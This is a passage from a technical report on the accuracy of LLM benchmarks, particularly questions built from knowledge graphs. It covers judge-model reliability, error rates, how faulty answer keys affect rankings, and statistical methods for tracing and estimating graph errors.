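But many neutral statements are probably false. Few web pages contradict a detail that a model made up, so made-up details tend to be neutral too. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model, 76% of triples were neutral, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. Gemma is unlikely to know that many more true facts that the reference lacks. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 things that don't exist, Llama 4 Scout supplied "facts" about 91 of them and GPT-5.4 did so for 22.

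The treatment of neutral triples can change which model looks more accurate:

| Model | Entailed, % | Neutral, % | Contradicted, % | Precision with neutrals set aside, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 28.2 | 4.7 | 93.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.8 | 28.0 | 7.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 37.3 | 18.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 56.7 | 4.1 | 90.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.7 | 70.3 | 8.0 | 73.1 |
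| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 76.2 | 7.4 | 68.9 |

BeQu's published precision is the "entailed" column, which gives neutral triples no credit, as the closed-world reading would. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on that measure, but the two are level when neutral triples are excluded. A better estimate would require people to look up a sample of each model's neutral triples.

### What a model as judge costs

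A program scores a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, so a wrong score comes from the graph, the template or the distractors. With free text, a model does the scoring, and it can misread the graph or the answer and give a wrong score even when both are correct. Correcting an edge in the graph doesn't fix these errors, and they may not form a noticeable pattern.

Gemma agreed with human labels on 83% of a sample of 200 triples. The 17% disagreement is more than twice the contradiction rate, so small differences between models in the contradiction rate may not mean much. The project website, BeQu's *Beyond questions* (2026), describes an earlier version of the benchmark that used Llama 4 Scout as judge and reported F1 scores from 0.171 to 0.473, compared with 0.086 to 0.378 in the later version. The samples also changed, so the judge may not be the only cause of the difference, and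 scores from the two versions can't be compared.

The judge's instructions can matter more than its ability. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person label 900 answers to general questions, 499 of which contained no false claims. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 when its prompt treated unsupported additions as hallucinations, but 76 when the prompt distinguished unsupported claims from contradicted ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 with the first prompt and 54 with the second. An entailment classifier with a strict threshold flagged 468, because a short reference answer rarely implies everything in a longer response.

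KGHaluBench largely avoids this problem because its classifier tests the other direction, whether the long response implies one short fact. BeQu's precision score still has it, although the neutral label distinguishes absence from contradiction.

Instructions don't guarantee that a judge applies the intended reading, either. Belardinelli and colleagues told models exactly which relations were complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all their questions correctly, but only 62.2% of those where the local closed-world reading made an absent fact false. When it got these wrong, it usually answered "unknown". Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so the task was clear.

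A scoring program could avoid that error by having the judge only match each statement to the graph. Ordinary code would then look up whether the relation is complete and determine what a missing edge means.

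## Error rates compared with items written by models and by people

The published error rates don't show that graph-derived questions are more accurate than well-reviewed questions written by people or language models. Some graph-based benchmarks have few known errors, while others have wrong answers to most of their questions. The checks that produced these figures also measured different things.

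The table lists the cases where someone checked a sample of items. It includes *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds its graph with a language model.

| Benchmark | Who checked the graph | Who wrote the wording | What the check compared items with | Sample | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K12-Bench | Three teachers per edge | Templates | The graph | About 3,500 | 98.4 |
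| K12-Train | The same teachers | Mostly Qwen3 | The graph | About 227 | 96.9 |
| UniProt questions | UniProt's curators | Templates | A second agent's queries on the same graph | 30 | 100 |
| Semantic-KG | Nobody for this purpose | GPT-4o | The subgraph | 100 | 99 |
| WHO childhood illness test | The physician who wrote it | Templates | The same physician's judgement | 432 | Not given |
| KGQAGen-10k | Wikidata's volunteers | GPT-4.1 | Facts as of 2025 | 300 | 96.3 |
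| 16 older question sets | Nobody for this purpose | People, templates or a model | Facts as of 2025 | Over 1,000 | 57 |
| DRBencher | Nobody for this purpose | gpt-oss-120b | Stored facts, code and Wikipedia | 354 | 75.7 |
| KNIGHT | Nobody | GPT-4o-mini | The evidence given to the model | 600 | 82–93 |

The top four rows measure only agreement with a graph, so they aren't comparable with KGQAGen-10k's 96.3%, which measures whether the answers are true.

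The fairest comparison is between KGQAGen-10k and the 16 older sets, because Zhang and colleagues used the same protocol for both. The older sets are also based on graphs, so using a graph isn't enough to keep errors low. KGQAGen-10k probably had a lower error rate because its graph was recent and its program ran a query for every answer.

### KNIGHT, a graph that no person checked

KNIGHT generates multiple-choice questions about a topic such as biology. For each term, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o-mini writes an eight-part description and then extracts edges from it. The program removes near-duplicates and edges that conflict with Wikidata's types or with the descriptions, and repeats the process for each new node until it reaches a set distance from the topic.

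The prompt for the descriptions makes false edges more likely because it asks for case studies, applications and current research on every term. A Wikipedia summary often lacks these, so the model may fill the gaps from memory. The program discards descriptions that overlap too little with the retrieved text, but a description can pass this test and still contain a few invented details.

GPT-4o-mini also writes each question, with its answer and three distractors, from a path through the graph that is short for Level 1 questions and longer for Level 3. It then checks the questions against five criteria and rejects any that fail one. The criterion that exactly one option is *marked* as correct is weaker than it looks, because any properly formatted question meets it, even if a distractor is also right.

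Amanlou and colleagues used KNIGHT to make six sets with 3,592 questions in total, covering history, biology and mathematics at both levels. Subject experts reviewed 100 questions from each set and raised 106 flags. Because one question can have several flags, between 7% and 18% of the reviewed questions had at least one. The paper's own counts contradict its figure of under 5%, since experts flagged 10% of the Level 3 history questions just for being off topic. The range is 5% to 9% if only faults in the answer key or the options count.

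None of the five criteria measures whether the answer is true; the closest is whether it follows from the evidence the model had. A separate exercise gives a better indication of how often the keys are right. Experts answered questions themselves, with unlimited time and any resources, and matched the key about 98% of the time at Level 1 and 90% at Level 3. Some mismatches must be the experts' own mistakes, but up to about a tenth of the Level 3 keys could be wrong.

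### The same Wikipedia passages with and without a graph

Amanlou and colleagues also generated questions with parts of the system switched off. All versions below used the same model and Wikipedia retrieval step. The figures are averages over the six sets, and the last row gives the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model.

| Flags per 100 questions | Wikipedia only | With graph | With validator | With both |
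|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer doesn't follow from the evidence | 10.2 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Not exactly one correct option | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Options too similar | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Repeated question | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Off topic | 4.7 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Small model's accuracy, % | 99 | 80 | 99 | 78 |

Without the validator, adding the graph did little to improve accuracy. Unsupported answers fell from 10.2 to 7.7, which could be due to chance, and off-topic questions became five times as common, probably because longer paths lead away from the topic. With the validator, adding the graph cut unsupported answers from 9.0 to 5.2, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

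But the experts judged each version against its own evidence, which included the graph for versions that had one. Suppose GPT-4o-mini misreads an article and adds an edge from the Dray to Lake Tessen. In the graph version, the answer "Lake Tessen" follows from the evidence, so the expert doesn't flag it. If the model makes the same mistake while writing directly from the article, the expert sees only the article and flags the answer. The graph could therefore lower the number of flags without making more answers true.

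The graph's clearest effect was to make the questions harder. A small model could answer almost every question written from Wikipedia alone, so those questions would be useless for comparing models. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the lower accuracy on questions written with the graph, but probably not most of it, because GPT-4o's answers matched 86–87% of the keys at Level 3.

KNIGHT also ranks six models in the same order as the average of MMLU and five other standard tests. This is weak evidence that its answer keys are right, because the models range from GPT-4o to one with two billion parameters, and a test with many wrong keys could still separate them.

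### Questions that a model wrote without a graph

For *BenchBench* (2026), language models wrote 16,669 questions in several subjects and formats. Two people reviewed a sample chosen to cover different models and quality levels. Of the 146 questions that both rated, at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five, or 3.4% (95% interval about 1.5% to 8%). Both reviewers found a fatal flaw in only one question, or 0.7%.

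*MIRROR* (2026), which tests whether models can judge their own abilities, also has items that language models wrote and checked. One author relabelled 420 of them without seeing the automatic labels and disagreed with 42. Of these disagreements, 35 were parsing errors in a single experiment. The other experiments had seven disagreements in 200 items, or 3.5%.

These rates are close to KGQAGen-10k's 3.7%, but they may be too low. Reviewers can easily miss a plausible wrong answer if they don't look it up, and not every error counts as a fatal flaw.

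These error rates also don't mean that a model's first drafts are this good. For *KLEAR* (2026), a model rewrote questions from Korean benchmarks to produce 1,964 candidates, of which 287 entered the final set. Most of the others failed automated checks. The published rates imply that about 301 reached human reviewers, who initially rejected 49. Every reviewer had to approve a question on all five criteria, so many of the 49 may have had correct answers.

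Without human review, a benchmark can include questions that their sources don't support. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, found a question about which couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and doesn't mention a Sigurjón, and the answer key gives Salvör's parents. Another Icelandic set, in which people corrected a model's questions and answers, was much better but still had some errors.

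A second language model is a poor substitute for those people. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested model validators on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs. The validators caught only 9–20% of the faulty pairs, while a single human judge caught 47%. They still agreed with the majority of human judges on about 94–95% of all pairs, because most pairs were fine. KNIGHT's validator may have a similar weakness, although checking an answer against a passage is a different task from judging grammar.

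### Questions that people wrote

Items written by people also contain many errors. The best-known example is MMLU, a 2020 test with questions from 57 subjects, many of them taken from exams. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that Gema and colleagues had people re-annotate a sample and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. It also cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten standard test sets. In ArabicMMLU, faulty answer keys limit the highest achievable score to about 96%.

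Much higher rates come from *SALUS* (2026), an audit of two benchmarks called BIRD and Spider. Each item has a question and a database query, both written by people, and the model has to write a query that gives the right result. AI agents flagged suspicious items, and people labelled random samples of 200 to measure how often the agents were right. The audit then corrected the flagged share for the agents' mistakes. The standard formula for this is

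e = (f − b) / (a − b)

where e is the true error rate, f the share of items flagged, a the share of faulty items that the agents flag and b the share of sound items that they flag by mistake.

The estimated error rate for Spider is 27%, with a 95% interval of 21% to 33%. For BIRD it is 37% (30% to 43%), even after a revision in November 2025. The previous version had an estimated rate of 39%.

BIRD and Spider are a useful comparison because their questions, like those in AuthentiCity and the UniProt set, are about the contents of a database. Most of the errors must therefore come from the questions and queries. In the UniProt set, probably no more than 4% of the keys are wrong. Its developers had seven templates to get right, while BIRD's annotators had to write a new query for each question. BIRD's questions are also more varied, and some of the errors may be ambiguities that wouldn't change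 the answer, but the gap in error rates is large enough to suggest that templates prevent many mistakes.

Questions with several correct answers seem hard to write well, whatever the method. For *SATA-BENCH* (2025), annotators reviewed 1,650 "select all that apply" questions that had passed earlier filters and discarded 93 (5.6%).

### Error counts that aren't error rates

Some audits look only at questions that models get wrong. This finds errors quickly but doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reviewers checked 237 facts for which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. That is 18% of the facts they checked but under 2% of the full set. They found three more errors in a sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed.

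*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test on long documents, has the same limitation and states that its overall error rate "remains unmeasured". The *Jais 3* audit of Arabic benchmarks can't find faults in questions where all its selected models match the answer key, so it would miss an error in the key if every model had learned the same mistake.

### An experiment that would settle the question

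None of these studies compares questions made from the same source with and without a *validated* graph. KNIGHT comes closest, but nobody checked its graph, and a language model wrote the questions in every version.

A better experiment could use one of the biology textbooks behind K12-KGraph and produce four sets of questions on the same concepts:

- a program fills templates from the graph that teachers checked
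- a language model writes from the same graph
- a language model writes from the textbook pages
- teachers write from the textbook pages

Each set would get the same number of expert hours, which the team could spend checking edges, writing questions or reviewing them. Otherwise, a lower error rate might only reflect more review.

Other teachers would then answer the questions with the textbook open, without seeing the key or knowing where a question came from. Whenever their answer differed from the key, a specialist would decide which was right. This would avoid KNIGHT's problem because every set would be checked against the same evidence. Each set would need about 750 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level. No two questions in a set should use the same edge, since one false edge could otherwise cause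 several errors.

Comparing the two sets written by the model would show the effect of the graph, and comparing the two made from the graph would show the effect of templates.

### Checking edges or checking questions

Validating a knowledge graph can take more judgements than reviewing the questions built from it. K12-KGraph has 33,963 nodes and edges for a benchmark of 23,640 questions. Three teachers judged each node and edge, which makes about 102,000 judgements. Having three people review every finished question would have taken about 71,000.

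An edge is usually quicker to judge than a four-option question, though. If an edge or node takes 20 seconds and a question takes a minute, checking everything once takes about 190 hours for the graph and 390 for the questions. The graph is no longer faster to check once an edge or node takes more than about 42 seconds. Some prerequisite edges probably take longer than that, while the many edges that only place a section in a chapter take almost no time.

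The graph saved no review time in the first version of the WHO childhood illness test, because the physician checked all 432 questions after writing the graph. Lundin and colleagues describe building the graph as one-time work that saves effort when the program generates more questions. This is the better argument for a graph, because a second set of questions needs little new checking if the edges and templates are sound, whereas a second version of KLEAR would need people to review another 300 questions.

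Building a graph with a language model takes far less effort, but the graph is less accurate. KNIGHT took between 3.5 and 41 minutes to produce each of its question sets and used about 600 tokens per question. *LearnOpt* cites a model-built graph with over a million nodes in which 89.3% of the edges were correct. At that rate, about one in nine questions built from a single edge would be based on a false one.

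Fixing faulty questions also takes people's time. When KLEAR's reviewers explained their objections, the model's revisions saved 35 of the 49 rejected questions. Revision without people seems less reliable. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), models tried to repair questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. An automatic checker found new writing flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions, though no expert confirmed them.

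### What edges can't ask

Graph-derived questions may also have fewer errors because they are simpler. A writer has fewer chances to make a mistake in a question about which river a town lies on than in a medical case with a page of symptoms, but the medical case may be a better test of a doctor or a model.

The types of nodes and edges in a graph limit which questions a program can generate from it. K12-Bench has no mathematics questions in its Evidence family, for example, because the mathematics part of the graph has no experiments. A teacher could easily write a similar question about which proof establishes a theorem, but the program can't generate one until someone adds proofs to the graph.

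DRBencher uses formulas to extend the range of questions, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for reasoning that a program can carry out as a fixed computation. This excludes open-ended synthesis, argument and most causal explanation. Amanlou and colleagues expect graphs to be less useful in physics, where much of the knowledge is in equations and constants.

A language model can write more varied questions from the same edges, as it did for K12-Train, but someone then has to check the wording. If a benchmark needs both simple facts and complex cases, it may make sense to generate the factual questions from a graph and have experts write the cases.

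## How a wrong or missing edge spreads, and how it is traced

A graph in which 98% of the edges are true sounds reliable, but most test questions depend on several edges at once. Let p be the chance that an edge is true and k the number of edges behind an item. If errors strike edges independently, the chance that all of them are true is

pᵏ

With p = 0.98 and k = 3, this comes to 0.98³, or about 94.1%. If each of the three distractors also has a 2% chance of being true because of a missing edge, the share of sound items drops to 0.98⁶, or about 88.6%. Faulty wording would lower that share further.

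Accuracy varies a lot between real graphs. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) used samples in which annotators had judged 99% of YAGO's edges and 85% of DBpedia's to be true. At those rates, all three edges behind an item would be true 97% of the time for YAGO and 61% for DBpedia. False edges therefore probably explain few of the faults in Dynamic-KGQA, which uses YAGO and had a correct answer for only 45% of its audited items.

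### When errors aren't independent

Edges are often right or wrong together, and *KGEval* (2016) uses this to estimate a graph's accuracy. An edge that places a stadium in the city of Detroit implies that Detroit is a city, so confirming the first edge confirms the second. In a small example graph, checking three of eight edges is enough to work out the accuracy of the whole graph. Likewise, if a program matches a company to the wrong Wikidata entry, every clue about that company will probably be wrong.

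If 2% is the right error rate for the edges that items actually use, this can only move the 94.1% to somewhere between 94% and 98%. The share of items with only true edges would be 98% if the three edges behind an item were always all true or all false, and 94% if no two false edges ever appeared in the same item. Assuming independence is therefore close to assuming the worst case.

That last condition is more doubtful. K12-Bench selects distractors close to the correct answers, where missing edges are most likely, so 2% may be too low for them. Difficulty filters like DRBencher's further raise the share of faulty questions.

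### One false edge, many faulty items

Suppose again that the Dray drains into a marsh, but the graph has an edge from the Dray to Lake Tessen. At least three items have a wrong key: "What does the Dray flow into?", "Which of these rivers flow directly into Lake Tessen?" and the chain question that starts from Port Hask.

One wrong or missing edge can affect many pairs because K12-Bench counts indirect prerequisites as well as direct ones. Suppose the graph wrongly puts A before B, A has 10 prerequisites of its own, and 50 later concepts build on B. The false edge connects 11 concepts to 51 others, creating up to 561 false pairs. If a true edge is missing in the same position, up to 561 true pairs disappear, and the program may use them as distractors.

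Faults therefore come in batches. So do a model's successes and failures, because a model that doesn't know a fact will probably fail most of the items built from it. The usual 95% interval for a score s on n items is

s ± 1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/n)

which treats each item as a separate piece of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that this makes intervals too narrow when items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. It recommends clustered standard errors, which measure how much the scores within a group move together. For equal groups of m items with a correlation of ρ between them, the interval widens by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

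A score of 88% on 1,000 items, with ten items built from each edge, has a 95% confidence interval of ±2.0 points if the items are independent and ±3.9 points if the correlation between items from the same edge (ρ) is 0.3. If all ten items from an edge always succeed or fail together, the interval is ±6.4 points, the same as for a benchmark of 100 independent items.

An item with three edges belongs to three groups, so no grouping is perfect, but grouping by textbook section or central entity seems a reasonable compromise. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that clustered intervals also fail when there is little data, which would apply to the 29 follow-up questions in the WHO childhood illness test. Shared edges also affect audits. If ten faulty items in a sample all come from one edge, the audit has found one mistake, and its error rate is less certain than the usual formula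 implies.

### What wrong keys do to scores and rankings

If a share e of the keys is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − e. In general, the score is

S = (1 − e) · r + e · w

where r is the model's accuracy on items with correct keys and w is the share of wrong keys that it matches. If two models have the same w, wrong keys only shrink the gap between them. With 5% wrong keys, a two-point lead becomes 1.9 points.

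The order of the models can change if one model matches more of the wrong keys than the others. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' responses. One agreed with 78% of the keys that their method flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmarks' data in training, but they could not check because its training data isn't public.

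Those two figures can reverse a ranking when 5% of the keys are wrong. A model with r = 99% and w = 38% scores 95.95%, while a model with r = 97% and w = 78% scores 96.05%. A system that looks up its answers in the benchmark's own graph, as some do with Freebase for WebQSP, is an extreme case.

Wrong answer keys matter most when models score close to 100%, because the wrong keys can then outnumber the models' real mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and about 5% of its questions were faulty. On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions or keys caused more than half of the apparent model errors. These faults had also obscured real errors, since on most of the corrected sets every model from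 early 2025 still made at least one mistake.

Badly written questions can also change rankings. When *BenchMarker* (2026) removed items with writing errors from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the ranks of ten models shifted by up to two places, more than when it removed items at random.

### Tracing an error to its edge

Graph-derived items have an advantage here, because a program can record where each one came from. A full tracing procedure would look like this:

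1. Store the edges, query, template and distractor rule behind every item.
2. Give the items to several strong models and flag those where most models agree on an answer that differs from the key.
3. For each edge, count how many of its items have a flag.
4. Compare the most suspicious edges with their source.
5. Correct, remove or add edges, and record the reason.
6. Rerun the queries and regenerate every item whose key or options change.
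7. Rescore the models and publish a new version of the benchmark.

Suppose the river valley were real and the models could reliably answer questions about it. They would reject the keys of the three items about the Dray. The edge from Port Hask to the Dray is also used in one of these items, but the models would accept the key to "Which river does Port Hask lie on?", so that edge is probably correct. The only edge all three items share is from the Dray to Lake Tessen.

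A good map then shows the marsh, and someone corrects the edge. The "select all" item keeps its wording and options, but the Marn is now its only correct answer, so a program can rescore the old responses. The chain question's options didn't include the marsh, so it needs new ones, and the models have to answer it again.

The second step has the best evidence behind it. Land and Bikel used the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks and described the chance that a model matches an item's key with a formula from educational testing:

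P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. Their program fits each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flags the item if d = 0 fits better, which happens when stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones.

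The method flagged 874 of about 19,000 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding debatable ones, 95% had wrong keys. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong, so the test partly measures whether strong models agree. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), human experts reviewed items flagged by a similar analysis of nine benchmarks and found that up to 84% were faulty.

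Counting how many of the ten strongest models reject a key works almost as well: 91.5% of the 200 keys it ranked most suspicious were wrong. The number of models matters more than the choice of method. With only seven models, the share of wrong keys among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71% for the curve-fitting method, and the simple count did slightly better at 75%. Liang and colleagues first tested K12-Bench on ten models and Lundin and colleagues tested five, so their existing results would give at best a rough list of suspect keys.

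None of the seven benchmarks was built from a graph, so these figures don't show how much the third step would add. It should help most when each edge has several items. If an edge has only one item and that item is flagged, the fault could just as easily be in the template or the distractors as in the edge.

Grouping the flags by template and relation also helps decide whether the graph's author or the program's maintainer should fix the problem. If models reject the keys of one template whichever edge it uses, the wording is probably at fault, as when DRBencher's model turned "found in" into "produced by".

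A flag is only a reason to check the source, because strong models can all choose the same plausible distractor. They might also all follow WHO's 2019 advice for a young infant with fast breathing while the edge matches the 2014 booklet. The maintainers would then have to decide which edition the test covers.

### What tracing misses

Above all, tracing fails to find most missing edges. An unrecorded fact can be detected only if it appears among the options or in the models' answers. For example, if most models choose the same distractor, the graph may lack an edge showing that it is correct. But if the graph omits the Wenn and no question offers it as an option, no flag will reveal the omission.

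The method also misses a mistake in the graph when the models share it, so Vendrow and colleagues call their fault counts a lower bound. The *Jais 3* audit had the same limitation. Shared mistakes are a particular worry for Wikidata, because models may have learned the same false statements from Wikipedia or from Wikidata itself. Stale edges can also go undetected until newer models have learned about the change.

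Errors also spread when benchmarks reuse questions. Land and Bikel found errors from older benchmarks in newer ones, sometimes repeated in many variants of a single item. ComplexWebQuestions began as a copy of WebQSP's queries, but correcting an edge in WebQSP's graph would not fix ComplexWebQuestions unless someone made the correction there too.

### Repairs on record

Documented repairs are rare. Gao and colleagues corrected MetaQA's answers but not its graph, and AuthentiCity recomputes its answers after every rebuild. None of the graph-based benchmarks described here documents the whole cycle, from a flagged item to a repaired edge, regenerated items and new scores.

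The best-documented search for errors in a graph is *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The team compared part of the Clinical Knowledge Graph, which combines many biomedical databases, with current databases and research papers. This part has 484,955 nodes and almost 19 million edges. Experts made 225 checks of four kinds:

| What the experts checked | Checks |
|---|---|
| Whether a node should still exist | 45 |
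| Whether a node's details are right | 55 |
| Whether an existing edge is true | 58 |
| Whether an edge is missing | 67 |

The paper reports 96 conflicts. Its percentages imply that 29 concerned nodes and 67 concerned edges. Exactly 67 checks were for missing edges, so all the edge conflicts may have been missing edges, but the paper doesn't break that number down.

The experts took some of the cases from the databases' own lists of removed or changed entries, so the 96 conflicts don't mean that 43% of the graph is wrong. But the team had rebuilt the graph from current databases only a month earlier, so fresh data alone doesn't prevent conflicts. Lin and colleagues hope their approach will help with later corrections, but they don't report making any.

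BioKGBench also has 698 template questions about the same graph. As in the UniProt set, the graph's errors don't affect their keys.

### Estimating accuracy from a sample of edges

Nobody can check 19 million edges by hand, but a random sample gives an estimate of how many are true. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators check a small batch of edges, a program computes the accuracy and its interval, and both steps repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

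Suppose 196 of 200 sampled edges turn out to be true, an accuracy p̂ of 98%. The simplest 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which runs from 96.1% to 99.9%. This formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If all 200 edges were true, it would give an interval of zero width, as though the sample had proved the whole graph correct.

The Wilson interval avoids this:

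[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96 and n = 200, the Wilson interval for the share of true edges runs from 95.0% to 99.2%. If all 200 edges were true, it would run from 98.1% to 100%.

Even in the first result, the share of true edges could be anywhere from 95.0% to 99.2%, so the share of three-edge items with only true edges could be anywhere from 86% to 98%. The annotators would have to check roughly 750 edges to estimate the share of true edges to within about one percentage point.

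One way to reduce this work is to sample entities first, giving those with more edges a higher chance of selection, and then check a few edges of each. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) notes that several edges from the same group take less time to check than the same number drawn independently. An annotator who has found a good source on one protein can check five facts about it almost as quickly as one. But those facts may share an error, so the interval has to account for the grouping.

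Marchesin and Silvello recommend Bayesian credible intervals. A 95% credible interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the sample and a prior assumption. Their algorithm tries several priors and stops when one gives an interval with the required precision. In high-precision cases, this reduced annotation effort by up to 47%.

Sampling edges in proportion to the number of items that use them would be better for a benchmark. A false prerequisite behind 500 items matters more than one behind a single item, but both are equally likely to be drawn in a plain random sample. Whatever the sampling method, the estimate does not cover missing edges.

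### Can language models check the edges?

Shami and colleagues tested this with FactCheck, a benchmark of 13,530 edges that people had already labelled or that researchers had deliberately made false. GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged each edge, first from memory with three kinds of prompt, and then with passages from web searches.

The table shows F1 for finding false edges. The last column is the F1 of a useless checker that calls every edge false.

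| Source of the edges | Edges | True, % | From memory | With web search | Calling every edge false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 2,800 | 54 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.63 |
| DBpedia | 9,344 | 85 | 0.20–0.37 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.26 |
| YAGO | 1,386 | 99 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02 |

The models did well only on FactBench, where almost half the edges are false because researchers altered true ones. On YAGO they did no better than the useless checker. A majority vote among the four open models didn't help much, with an F1 of at most 0.40 on DBpedia and 0.02 on YAGO.

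These are small models from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better. But rare errors are difficult for any checker. YAGO's sample has about 14 false edges. Suppose a better model finds 13 of them and wrongly rejects only 5% of the true edges, or 69 edges. Deleting everything it rejects would remove 13 false edges but leave 69 true ones missing.

A better use of language models is to guide which edges people check. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) combines the verdicts of several models to sort edges into groups that are likely to have similar accuracy. People then check a sample from each group. If the models are often wrong, the groups are less useful, but the accuracy estimate still rests on human judgements. This method cut annotation costs by 11% to 54% compared with other sampling methods.

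### Relations that allow only one value

Missing edges are less risky when a relation can have only one value. Under the rule that a river flows directly into only one body of water, the Orrel is a safe distractor for Lake Tessen, even under the open-world reading. The relation "lies on" has no such rule.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ERBench*, built a benchmark on this principle from databases of films, footballers, airports, music and books. They used functional dependencies, which are rules of the form X → Y, meaning that the values of X determine the value of Y. For films, the rule is

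title, year → director, length

The first Harry Potter film, from 2001, lasts 152 minutes. The program can therefore use any other length from the database as a false option, without checking whether the film might have a second length that nobody recorded.

In the simple model, this removes the risk of true distractors if the edge behind the key is true. The share of sound items rises from 88.6% to 94.1%. Wrong and stale edges remain a problem because a false length in the database would make the key wrong and could make the true length a distractor.

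The rule itself also has to hold. Some films have two directors, and two films can share a title and a year. Oh and colleagues leave the database's owner to decide whether a rule is valid. Adding a date can help. For example, Oh and colleagues' rule for footballers says that nationality, club and shirt number determine the player, but only for 2019. A date would also help with DRBencher's financial questions.

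Such rules can also reveal errors, as with the 82 UniProt entries that have two values where the ontology allows one.

ERBench also checks whether a model's explanation contains the fact needed to answer the question. On yes-or-no questions about airports where the correct answer was "yes", GPT-4 was right 68% of the time, but only 20% of its responses had both the right answer and the right fact. So when a model can guess the answer, its agreement with the answer key is weak evidence that the edge is correct, and tracing would work better on questions that are hard to guess.

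### Lists that someone has declared complete

Many useful relations have several values, so a single-value rule can't cover them. The alternative is to declare parts of the graph complete, like the tourist board's list of flights. A geographer could confirm that the graph lists every river flowing directly into Lake Tessen, or a teacher could confirm that it lists every direct prerequisite of entropy in a particular textbook.

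The program would store each declaration with its author's name and the date. It would write "select all", counting and "which of these does not" questions only where a declaration covers the whole query. Elsewhere, it would keep to single-valued relations or accept any correct answer. These restrictions would reduce the number of questions. A wrong declaration could also spread as widely as a wrong edge.

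Before declaring a list complete, two people can make their own lists without looking at the graph. If one teacher finds 40 prerequisites in a chapter, the other finds 36, and 32 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the true total is

40 × 36 / 32 = 45

Together the two teachers found 44 prerequisites, so they probably missed about one of an estimated 45. If the graph contains only 33 of the 44, roughly a quarter of the prerequisites are missing. The estimate of 45 assumes that the teachers overlook prerequisites independently. Two teachers who trained with the same textbook probably overlook some of the same ones, so the true total may be higher.
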